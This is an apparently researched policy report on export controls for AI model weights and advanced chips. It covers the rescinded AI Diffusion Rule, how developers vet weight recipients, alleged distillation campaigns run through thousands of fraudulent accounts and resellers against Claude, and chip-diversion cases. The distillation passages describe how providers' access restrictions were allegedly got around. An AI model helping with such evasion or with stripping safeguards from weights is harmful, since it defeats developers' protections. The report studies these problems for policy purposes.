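The provider first had to work out whether the model would cross the threshold, which it could not tell from its own billing records alone. If the subsidiary had already used 8 × 10^25 operations with another company and wanted 4 × 10^25 more, the finished model would cross the threshold, but the provider's records would show less than half of that amount. The provider therefore had to ask whether the customer was starting from scratch or from an existing model, and how much training that model had already had.

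Next the provider had to find the ultimate parent's headquarters, which the 2024 cloud proposal had not strictly required. If the parent is listed on a stock exchange, its annual report will usually name its main subsidiaries, and the company register in its home country can confirm where it is based. The provider can check much less about a private group, and would have to start from whatever the subsidiary disclosed.

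The provider then had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. No outside record can prove this, so the most useful evidence is probably paperwork the customer produced for other reasons, such as an agreement between parent and subsidiary on who will own the model, or a plan that names the data centres where it will run. After training, the provider's network logs can show that a large file was sent to a foreign address, but by then the export has already happened.

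If the customer said it planned to export the weights, the provider had to apply for a licence as required or tell the customer to do so before exporting. If the customer said it did not, and its documents were consistent with that answer, the provider could treat the flag as resolved. If the answers were evasive or contradictory, the general guidance was to hold back or to submit the facts to BIS and wait. A provider that went ahead anyway risked liability for aiding and abetting if the weights were then exported without a licence.

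Withholding the weights is awkward once a model exists. They normally sit in storage that the customer rents and can download from at will. The provider would have to block the customer from its own files after a very expensive training run, and would want a contract that allowed this. The flag concerned computing that a company "will be providing", so the sensible time to ask was before the run began.

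### Who counts as the recipient

In the Swiss case, the Delaware subsidiary is the first recipient and receives the weights inside the United States. That transfer is not an export, so neither the subsidiary nor the cloud company needs a licence for it. When the subsidiary sends the file to Switzerland, its parent becomes the recipient. That export would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The exception for trusted destinations would not have applied because the group's headquarters is in Switzerland.

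Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent employees of companies "headquartered in or with an ultimate parent headquartered in" a trusted destination. On a literal reading, the Delaware subsidiary might qualify because its own headquarters is American. But BIS wrote Red Flag 28 because it distrusted such subsidiaries, so it may not have intended this.

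An American developer that copies its own model to a data centre it runs in Brazil, to give Brazilian users faster answers, is exporting the weights even though the owner has not changed. The users receive only the model's answers. The recipient of the weights is the developer itself, or a Brazilian subsidiary whose ultimate parent is American, so the exception applies and the developer needs no licence if the site meets the security standards.

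The result could change if a Brazilian company ran the servers on the developer's behalf, because that company, headquartered outside the 19, would arguably be obtaining the weights. The rule was explicit for data centre operators on BIS's approved list: outside the trusted destinations, they could store controlled weights only at sites that companies from those destinations owned or operated. An exporter would therefore have had to read the operating contract to see who controlled the machines, rather than rely on the name on the building.

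### Would it have worked?

BIS's main argument for the control was that a copied weight file works as well as the original and cannot be recalled. Sending the two-terabyte file over a one-gigabit connection would take under five hours, while training a model at the threshold would occupy 20,000 H100s for almost five months. A buyer who cannot get enough chips to train a model could therefore get around chip controls by obtaining the finished weights. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, chemical weapons, which is harder to do without the weights. BIS concluded that even one diversion could do extreme damage.

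The protection from this control depends heavily on how far closed models stay ahead of published ones. If a free model is nearly as good, refusing a licence delays the recipient very little. BIS acknowledged this in its relative test, which released closed models from control as open ones overtook them. The exemption for published weights is harder to defend on security grounds, because it let a developer lawfully publish to the whole world weights that it could not send to one drug company in Switzerland. BIS was in effect relying on commercial secrecy to prevent that, and it did find that developers guarded their most advanced closed models closely.

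That secrecy also suggests that few developers wanted to give frontier weights to outsiders anyway. The control would probably have mainly affected developers' own data centres abroad and foreign groups that trained on American clouds.

Screening recipients does not stop an intruder from copying weights from the developer's servers, or an employee from leaving with them. BIS set a serious security standard to address theft, but it applied only under the exception and the scheme for approved data centres. A developer that kept its weights in its home country and used neither had no duty under the rule to protect them. The licence requirement could limit the number of poorly secured copies abroad, but it did not make the original any more secure.

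The threshold would also have become outdated, for the same reasons that Egan and Heim wanted theirs reviewed regularly. If published models kept pace, the relative test would have solved part of the problem by releasing older models above 10^26 operations from control. But it could not account for better algorithms. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, by 2027 they could match a 2025 threshold model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and code 4E091 would not cover the result. Lowering the threshold, unlike raising it, would have required a new rule. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

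### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

The dispute over the rule was about chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD had argued that the limits could push some countries towards Chinese suppliers, and that the European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for some EU members. The Commerce Department said that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. These objections did not address the argument for controlling model weights, but the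 weight controls were removed along with the rest of the rule.

The announcement left the regulations unchanged. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. A developer that exported covered weights without a licence that summer would have been breaking a rule still in the regulations, while relying on an instruction to officials that a later under secretary could reverse. Pillsbury, another law firm, observed that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release containing the announcement was itself a "rule".

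Chip exporters had a similar problem, but the control on chips, unlike the one on weights, predated the Diffusion Rule. The rule had moved an existing licence requirement, for chips going to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, from one part of the EAR to another, and exporters wondered whether it still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed it did.

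On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on renting out advanced chips that also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule was scheduled to be published and take effect on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as writing in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Code 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months. Red Flag 28 was part of the same package, and it would have nothing to apply to without 4E091 because its wording depended on that code.

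### What the law requires of a sender now

With 4E091 gone, closed weights generally fall into the large residual class of items that the EAR cover but the control list does not name. Exporters can send such items to most of the world without a licence. The remaining duties depend on who receives the weights, what they are for and where they are going:

- A sender needs a licence to supply a party on the Entity List, whose restrictions usually extend to everything subject to the EAR. The Affiliates Rule will widen this duty when it returns in January 2027.
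- It needs a licence if it knows, in the EAR's broad sense of the word, that the weights are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles, or for certain military and intelligence users. These are the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which BIS stressed when it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).
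- Embargoes on countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea still apply, as do the Treasury's sanctions on listed persons and the companies they own.
- A model built for a weapon system may fall under the State Department's separate rules on arms exports.

If the recipient is not on any list and raises no red flags, export law does not require the developer to verify its identity, trace its ultimate parent or inspect its security. The Swiss subsidiary can now send its model home, and the American developer can put its weights in a Brazilian data centre without guards.

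An American developer could apparently also license its weights to a Chinese company that is not on any list and has no military connection that the developer knows of, although selling that company a single H100 would require a licence.

The November 2026 rule closes a small part of this gap. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it covers data centre customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a licence if it rents out enough chips to a local firm that is training a model for a Chinese company. The requirement applies to exported chips and the computing they provide, but not to finished model weights stored on a server in the United States.

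Congress has not replaced the control either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign adversaries' use of chips through the cloud, has not become law. That bill addresses access to computing, not the transfer of weights. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill, came closer to covering weights because it would have given BIS explicit authority to control exports of AI systems, but that Congress ended without passing it.

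Two other laws address the security of weights, but neither restricts who may receive them or requires developers to identify a recipient's owner. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer.

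## How holders of model weights check recipients where no law requires it

Developers vetted people who asked for their weights before code 4E091 existed, and they can continue to do so without it. With no legal minimum, each developer decides how much to find out about each recipient. Some ask only for an email address, while others negotiate a contract that specifies which machines may run the weights.

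### The LLaMA release

An early attempt by Meta to vet recipients failed within about a week. On 24 February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, intended for researchers who lacked the computing power to train such models. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. The licence allowed only noncommercial use.

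On 3 March, a week after Meta began receiving access requests, someone posted a link to the LLaMA models on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link led to a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. A Meta spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. According to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, someone with approved access had most likely leaked the models, and Meta was filing requests to take copies down.

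Vetting applicants one at a time does little to prevent a leak, because every recipient gets the complete file. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 researchers, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, whether on purpose or through a careless colleague or a stolen password. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring it below 10%, each recipient's chance would have to be less than one in 9,500, and confirming that someone works at a university is far from enough to establish that.

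If a weight holder misjudges one recipient in 1,000, that recipient can pass copies to anyone, including applicants the holder turned away, whereas a chip seller who makes the same mistake loses control only of that customer's chips. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

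In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used and what safeguards it had against redistribution. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's machines. Either option would have kept the weights with Meta, though the senators accepted that some research and testing is easier with the full model.

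### Gated downloads

Many developers now distribute weights through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Models there are open to everyone by default, but authors can "gate" them so that users must request access, a process described in the site's documentation, *Gated models*.

An applicant needs a Hugging Face account and must agree to share their username and email address with the model's author. The author can also ask for details such as the applicant's company, country or intended use, and add a checkbox for accepting the licence. Unless the author chooses manual approval, the site grants access as soon as the applicant submits the request, without the author assessing them.

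With manual approval, the author decides whom to approve, and Hugging Face does not prescribe any checks. An author who wants better evidence has to collect it elsewhere. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, users had to apply on Meta's own website. A developer that takes applications this way can use a script to send its decisions to Hugging Face. Hugging Face can itself determine roughly where a user is connecting from, and authors whose licences forbid distribution in the European Union can have it block users there by IP address.

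Hugging Face grants access only to individuals. A person has no ultimate parent company, so the ownership question that matters so much for chips comes up only if the model's author asks about an employer and investigates the answer. The reseller in the illustrative order would at least have obtained an extract from a company register.

The author can withdraw access at any time, but this only stops further downloads. The list of approved users can also omit people who use the weights. Exoscale, a cloud company, lets a customer import a gated model with one approved user's access token, then runs the model from its own stored copy. The customer's colleagues could then use the model without appearing on the author's list.

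### Biological models and closed weights

Recipients of a biological model deserve closer attention if the model could help someone design a pathogen. In November 2024 Google DeepMind released the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, to researchers who applied through a form, and it kept full discretion over whom to approve. The terms banned commercial use and let recipients share the weights only within their own organisations, so one approval could give many people at a university access. These terms protected Google's business at least as much as public safety. In the same month researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone could download.

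The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA, without screening recipients. It relied instead on leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This omission makes the recipient's identity less important, but someone with the weights could still try training the model on the missing data.

Closed-weight developers also hand over copies of their weights, because they sell through other companies' clouds. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, Amazon copies each model into accounts it operates. Amazon therefore receives the weights, and its customers get only the model's answers. The developer has to trust Amazon's security and depends partly on Amazon to vet the customers.

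Some banks and government agencies want to run a model on their own machines because they cannot send their data outside. Google announced in 2025 that it would offer Gemini this way, using confidential computing, which can also keep the customer from reading the weights. Deals like this are few and large, so the developer has time to establish which legal entity is signing, where the machines are and who administers them.

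The contract then imposes some of the restrictions that licence conditions would have imposed under the AI Diffusion Rule. It typically forbids the customer to copy the weights elsewhere, try to extract them or use the model's answers to train a competing model. A developer may also negotiate the right to inspect the installation and to require deletion of the weights when the contract ends. Most of these agreements are confidential, so it is hard to know how often inspections happen. The developer can sue a customer who breaks the terms, but the terms do not bind an outsider who obtains a leaked copy. The developer might try a copyright claim against that person, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

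### Refusing customers because of their owners

In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began restricting customers by ownership as well as location. It already barred use of its services in China and certain other regions, but companies from those regions were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibits use by any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from one of these regions, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to the Financial Times, as cited by The Decoder. TRT World quotes a commentator who called the policy the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

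This policy would cover the Delaware subsidiary that the 2024 cloud proposal could have missed, because Anthropic counts the parent company as an owner. But Anthropic's numerical test counts only stakes held by companies, so it would miss a Singapore company that a Chinese founder personally owned in full. Anthropic would then have to rely on its broader wording about control. The test would also miss a company exactly half owned from China, because it requires more than 50%, whereas the Affiliates Rule starts at 50%.

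Indirect ownership is harder to calculate. Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer. Multiplying those stakes gives the Beijing company 48% of the customer, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the customer, so tracing majority control would put the customer over the threshold. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which method applies, though its wording about control would allow a refusal either way.

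To apply the policy, a developer can check company registers, annual reports, payment details, email domains and the customer's login IP addresses. It can ask a large corporate customer for an ownership chart, but is much less likely to ask this of someone who signs up online and pays by card. If the customer is a Singapore company, the ownership register is closed to the developer, as it is to a chip reseller.

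The announcement does not list any documents that customers must provide and has no rule for customers whose owners Anthropic cannot identify. Anthropic could refuse them, but an online customer probably keeps the account until something else attracts attention. BIS is stricter about chips, since it treats uncertainty about a customer's owners as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

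### Extracting capabilities through the service

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around its restrictions to copy what Claude could do. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The method was distillation, in which a developer sends prompts to a strong model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading companies forbid outsiders to do so.

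The details of the three alleged campaigns come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | What Anthropic says linked the campaign to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
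| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic did not disclose which identity checks the accounts had passed, but it said the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It has since strengthened verification for all three. Applicants through these routes are hard to screen because a real student or new company may have very little on record.

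The laboratories allegedly got access through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. Checking the owner of one of those accounts would at best have led to the reseller. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, looking for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

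Individual accounts could look ordinary, judging by the figures for a later campaign. Kundu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, describes a letter of 10 June to two US senators in which Anthropic alleged that Alibaba's Qwen team had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 exchanges a day in total, or about 26 per account each day, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

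Kundu also reports that two days after the letter the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over concerns that China and other countries might exploit them, and that Anthropic then disabled public access to both worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government can therefore intervene even where it has set no general duty to screen users.

In September Anthropic published a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on activity it had disrupted since December. According to ThePrint, the report accused seven China-based laboratories and called Alibaba's campaign the largest. It also made a new kind of allegation against Moonshot. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, through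 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained its models on the answers. If the routing happened as alleged, correctly identifying the account holders would still not have identified the people who wrote the prompts. One of those people uploaded video surveillance data that included footage from outside Chinese military facilities.

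The accused companies have not publicly addressed the evidence. None of the three laboratories named in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic had also accused, did not respond to a request made outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against them.

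Anthropic's account deserves some caution because the company holds the underlying logs, competes with the companies it accuses, and advocates export controls, which it argues the alleged campaigns justify. But OpenAI made similar allegations to a congressional committee in February 2026, and NDTV Profit reports that US security agencies have accused Chinese companies of the same practice. Anthropic also says industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms.

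### Why copying behaviour is different from copying weights

In distillation, the original weights stay on the developer's servers. The copier trains different weights to imitate the stronger model on the kinds of task the copier asked it about. Code 4E091 covered only the weights themselves, so it would not have applied to the campaigns.

The copier also needs a capable model of its own to start from. If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February account produced 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process), the total would be 16 billion. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost 90 times as many. This fits Anthropic's argument that distillation still depends on access to advanced chips. It also makes it unclear how much the smaller campaigns mattered. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges, so the February figures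 alone only weakly support the claim that its progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

Distillation still defeats much of the purpose of screening recipients. A developer that refuses to give a Chinese laboratory its weights wants to keep certain abilities from it, but the laboratory can acquire some of them by training its own model on outputs collected through accounts that strangers opened. That model is unlikely to have the original's safeguards, because the laboratory chooses what to train on.

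The developer has more than one chance to notice a problem, because it sees every prompt and can close accounts while they are in use. However, Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned. Stricter checks at sign-up would make banned accounts harder to replace. BlueDot's introduction to customer checks for AI mentions identity documents, photographs and questions about intended use. It also warns that attaching verified identities to people's conversations could expose very private information, and this harm would fall mostly on legitimate users.

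### What happens after a refusal

Developers share some information about attackers, but there is no sign that they share a list of refused applicants. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, which can help them recognise the same network of accounts. On Hugging Face, a rejection applies to the author's own model, though a paying organisation can apply one decision to a whole collection if it owns every model in it.

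Even one company's decisions can conflict. A researcher in the United States, feiwen, reports in *Access approved on meta but rejected on huggingface* that Meta's website approved a request for the same models that Hugging Face showed as rejected. Several people in *Your request to access this repo has been rejected*, a discussion started by BeCarefulofYourNaoke, had the same experience, and some downloaded the weights from Meta instead. When Ricardo asked on a forum how to appeal against a refusal for Llama 2, another user pointed to ungated copies whose content was "basically the same".

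These alternatives may be the only remedy for an honest applicant whom a developer has wrongly refused. Hugging Face lets a model's author give a reason for refusal of up to 200 characters but does not require one, and a rejected user cannot apply again unless the author resets the request. One applicant, in *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, was turned down in less than 30 seconds, found no way to appeal and switched to Qwen, the Chinese model family made by Alibaba. Some refusals have been errors. In the discussion *Rejected and No Way of Resubmitting?*, a reply told users that a fault in the download process had been fixed and that they should resubmit. These posts do not show how common wrongful refusals are, because the people who post are those with complaints.

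When a weight holder refuses access without giving reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake or a policy. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001, an independent developer in China, asked Meta to review a refusal for SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images. In *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*, stone0218, who works for a media company in Chongqing, promised to obey trade controls and not to redistribute the weights. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. Meta may have refused all three because of their country, and hallowheart also because of the Entity List. An automatic filter may instead have rejected them for an unrelated reason.

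If developers shared their refusals, a prohibited buyer would find it harder to go from one to the next. But a researcher wrongly rejected by one company's filter could also lose access everywhere. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to have a way to correct such errors. A shared list would need one too, and a recorded reason for each refusal.

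## Front companies and lists of approved buyers

A refused applicant could get past a shared list of refusals by applying again under another company's name. Government lists of restricted parties have the same weakness. The chip designer Sophgo and the Singapore cloud company Aperia were not on those lists when they placed the orders that later drew investigators' attention. Both deny wrongdoing.

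### Sophgo and TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. The Chinese technology company Huawei was once among its largest customers. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

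In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department. Later that month Reuters reported that the chip matched one Sophgo had ordered, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo is a Chinese company affiliated with Bitmain, which makes machines for mining cryptocurrency.

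Neither Sophgo nor TSMC has published the order documents, so outsiders know that Sophgo ordered in its own name but not exactly what else it told TSMC. Sophgo said that it had complied with the law, had never done business with Huawei directly or indirectly, and had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report. Huawei said it had not used TSMC to make chips since the 2020 restrictions took effect. No one has publicly explained how the chip got into the processor.

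TSMC needed to know whether Sophgo was ordering for someone else. It also needed to know how powerful the finished product would be, since from October 2022 a chip above the BIS threshold required a licence for any Chinese customer. TSMC could not have answered either question from a government list. Its own files might have helped, because it had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei and could in principle have compared the designs. But BIS later noted that a foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file. In December 2024, after the teardown, BIS added its warning about new customers who want a product originally made for a listed company.

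The processor itself exposed the problem, but nobody outside Huawei's supply chain could examine it until Huawei had built it. By then TSMC had made many of the chips. Lennart Heim, whose work on cloud providers came up earlier, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government sources, put the number at more than two million, but neither figure comes from the companies.

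BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, three months after the teardown. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating with the Commerce Department. It wrote in its annual report that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who uses the final products.

### Aperia

Aperia was an official Nvidia cloud partner, so a supplier that checked it would have found a real business endorsed by Nvidia. The alleged deception was about where the servers would go.

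According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three Aperia executives falsely told Dell, Super Micro Computer and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The police also charged the man they say controlled another buyer, Luxuriate Your Life. In November 2023 he allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of the company and that it would keep the servers and lease them to others. If the police are right, Super Micro was talking to the man who controlled the buyer without knowing it. A Reuters report in ThePrint, *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, quotes charge sheets alleging a false promise that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient.

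Police allege that Aperia International was reselling servers during much of this period. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. On 13 November 2026, Singapore charged both companies and a man who held senior positions in them with acquiring the proceeds of fraud.

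Aperia's sales invoices would have contradicted the end-user statement from May 2024. Shipping papers might have contradicted it too, since Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the servers in the case had gone on to Malaysia, though he did not know whether they had stayed there. Suppliers had no right to see the invoices or the shipping papers. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

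In November 2026, Bloomberg used a financing record to trace some of Aperia's servers to Shanghai, as El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026) reports. A subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing had pledged 193 servers at a Shanghai data centre as collateral in January 2025. Chinese law requires companies to register certain details of such deals in a database run by the central bank's credit agency, and this filing included serial numbers. According to Bloomberg, 22 of the servers were Dell machines containing Nvidia H800 chips, and Dell had sold these machines to Aperia. The United States had restricted sales of the H800 to China in 2023.

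Alice Huang, who founded Shanghai Longteng and later the chip buyer Megaspeed, gave up her shares in Shanghai Longteng in 2017. The filings do not show how the subsidiary got the chips or whether she was involved. Neither the police nor Bloomberg has said that the 22 servers were among the 917.

The loan filing came too late to prevent the sale of the 22 servers. Dell stopped supplying Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. The filing could have alerted Dell to the danger of further sales a month earlier, but the connection took 22 months to become public. Users generally search the registry by the borrower's name, and Dell had no reason to look up a Shanghai company it had never dealt with.

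Loan filings are unusually good evidence because lenders need accurate records of which servers they may seize, regardless of export controls. A borrower could still pledge machines it does not have, so the match with Dell's sale matters.

Bloomberg used the same method on another server at the site, entering a serial number from a loan filing into a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The number belonged to a rack that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had assembled with 72 chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial number to a Malaysian customer it had supplied in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte requires its customers to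 give written assurances against diversion. It could evidently trace its own product quickly, but it did so only after journalists had found the server.

Other filings are much less informative. In Business Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China*, Reuters describes up to 764 servers and modules in the same registry but cautions that the records don't show whether they held prohibited chips. One deal was for 128 servers with 1,024 chips, the same size as the illustrative order, and a stated computing power of "989 PFLOPs". The chips may have been H100s, since an H100's 16-bit speed is about 989 teraFLOPS. But the H800 has the same speed, and companies could legally import it into China until October 2023.

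Aperia denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Infobae reports that his lawyer called the charges mistaken. Super Micro, which made 52 of the other servers in the January 2025 filing, said it had sold the machines in compliance with US export law and had not sold Nvidia chips to the Chinese companies linked to the site. Nvidia declined to comment on Bloomberg's findings. It had said earlier that Aperia was no longer an active customer when the chief executive was arrested.

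Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. The allegedly false answers that suppliers received about end use are now the basis of the criminal case, so asking the questions had some value.

### What incorporation papers prove

A buyer who wants to hide their identity needs a company to buy through, and many firms will set one up for a fee. International standards require these firms to identify the company's real owner. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how carefully the firms check their customers in a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as international consultants and emailed over 3,700 company formation firms in 182 countries, sending more than 7,400 emails that asked to set up a company while keeping their identity as private as possible.

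The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some came from a supposed customer in a country with little corruption, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and one version offered extra money for confidentiality. Comparing the replies showed how each detail changed firms' behaviour.

Many of the 7,400 approaches to firms got no answer. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for certified copies of identity documents, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them ask for certified copies less often. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

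The lax firms matter more than the average, because a buyer can shop around. If each reply has a 22% chance of coming from a firm that asks for nothing, a buyer who gets five independent replies has a 71% chance of finding at least one such firm, and a buyer who gets ten has a 92% chance.

An extract from a company register is still good evidence that a company exists and when it was formed. But if the register only records what a formation firm submitted, and that firm never identified its customer, the reseller in the illustrative order cannot learn the owner's name from the extract. The reseller needs evidence harder to create on demand, such as audited accounts, a lease and power contract for the data centre, or a bank's record of who funds the company.

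The experiment is more than a decade old, and some countries have tightened their rules since. Singapore, for instance, did so for company formation firms in 2025. The results also don't apply directly to Aperia, which had a real business, or Sophgo, an established designer. Better incorporation checks would probably not have stopped either order.

### How many chips have reached China

Estimates of how many chips have been diverted to China vary widely. US officials put the number at about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research institute Epoch AI gives a range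 of 290,000 to 1.6 million through the end of 2025, as quoted in The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026).

The Blaze reports Epoch's range but not how Epoch estimated it. A wide range is unsurprising because nobody can count a hidden trade directly. One approach is to subtract the chips that analysts can find in legitimate use from the number sold. Suppose suppliers shipped 2 million chips to a region, and analysts could place between 1.4 and 1.8 million of them in working data centres. Between 200,000 and 600,000 would be missing, so an uncertainty of one-eighth either way in the legitimate total would produce a threefold range in the number missing.

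Analysts can also add up the known cases and scale up the total to account for undiscovered ones. If the known cases came to 50,000 chips and made up between 5% and 25% of the trade, the full total would be between 200,000 and 1 million chips.

The Blaze describes Epoch's figure as a number of chips, but Epoch often measures computing power in H100 equivalents, in which one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. If this figure is in H100 equivalents, the number of physical chips would be lower.

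The officials' figure of 25,000 chips now looks too low. *The New York Times* found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). If most of the servers held eight chips, those three companies alone had about 3,000, more than a tenth of the officials' total. Officials have also since described the trade as worth billions of dollars, whereas 25,000 chips at $40,000 each would cost $1 billion. But 3,000 chips is only about 1% of Epoch's lower bound, so the higher estimates consist mostly of trade that nobody has documented.

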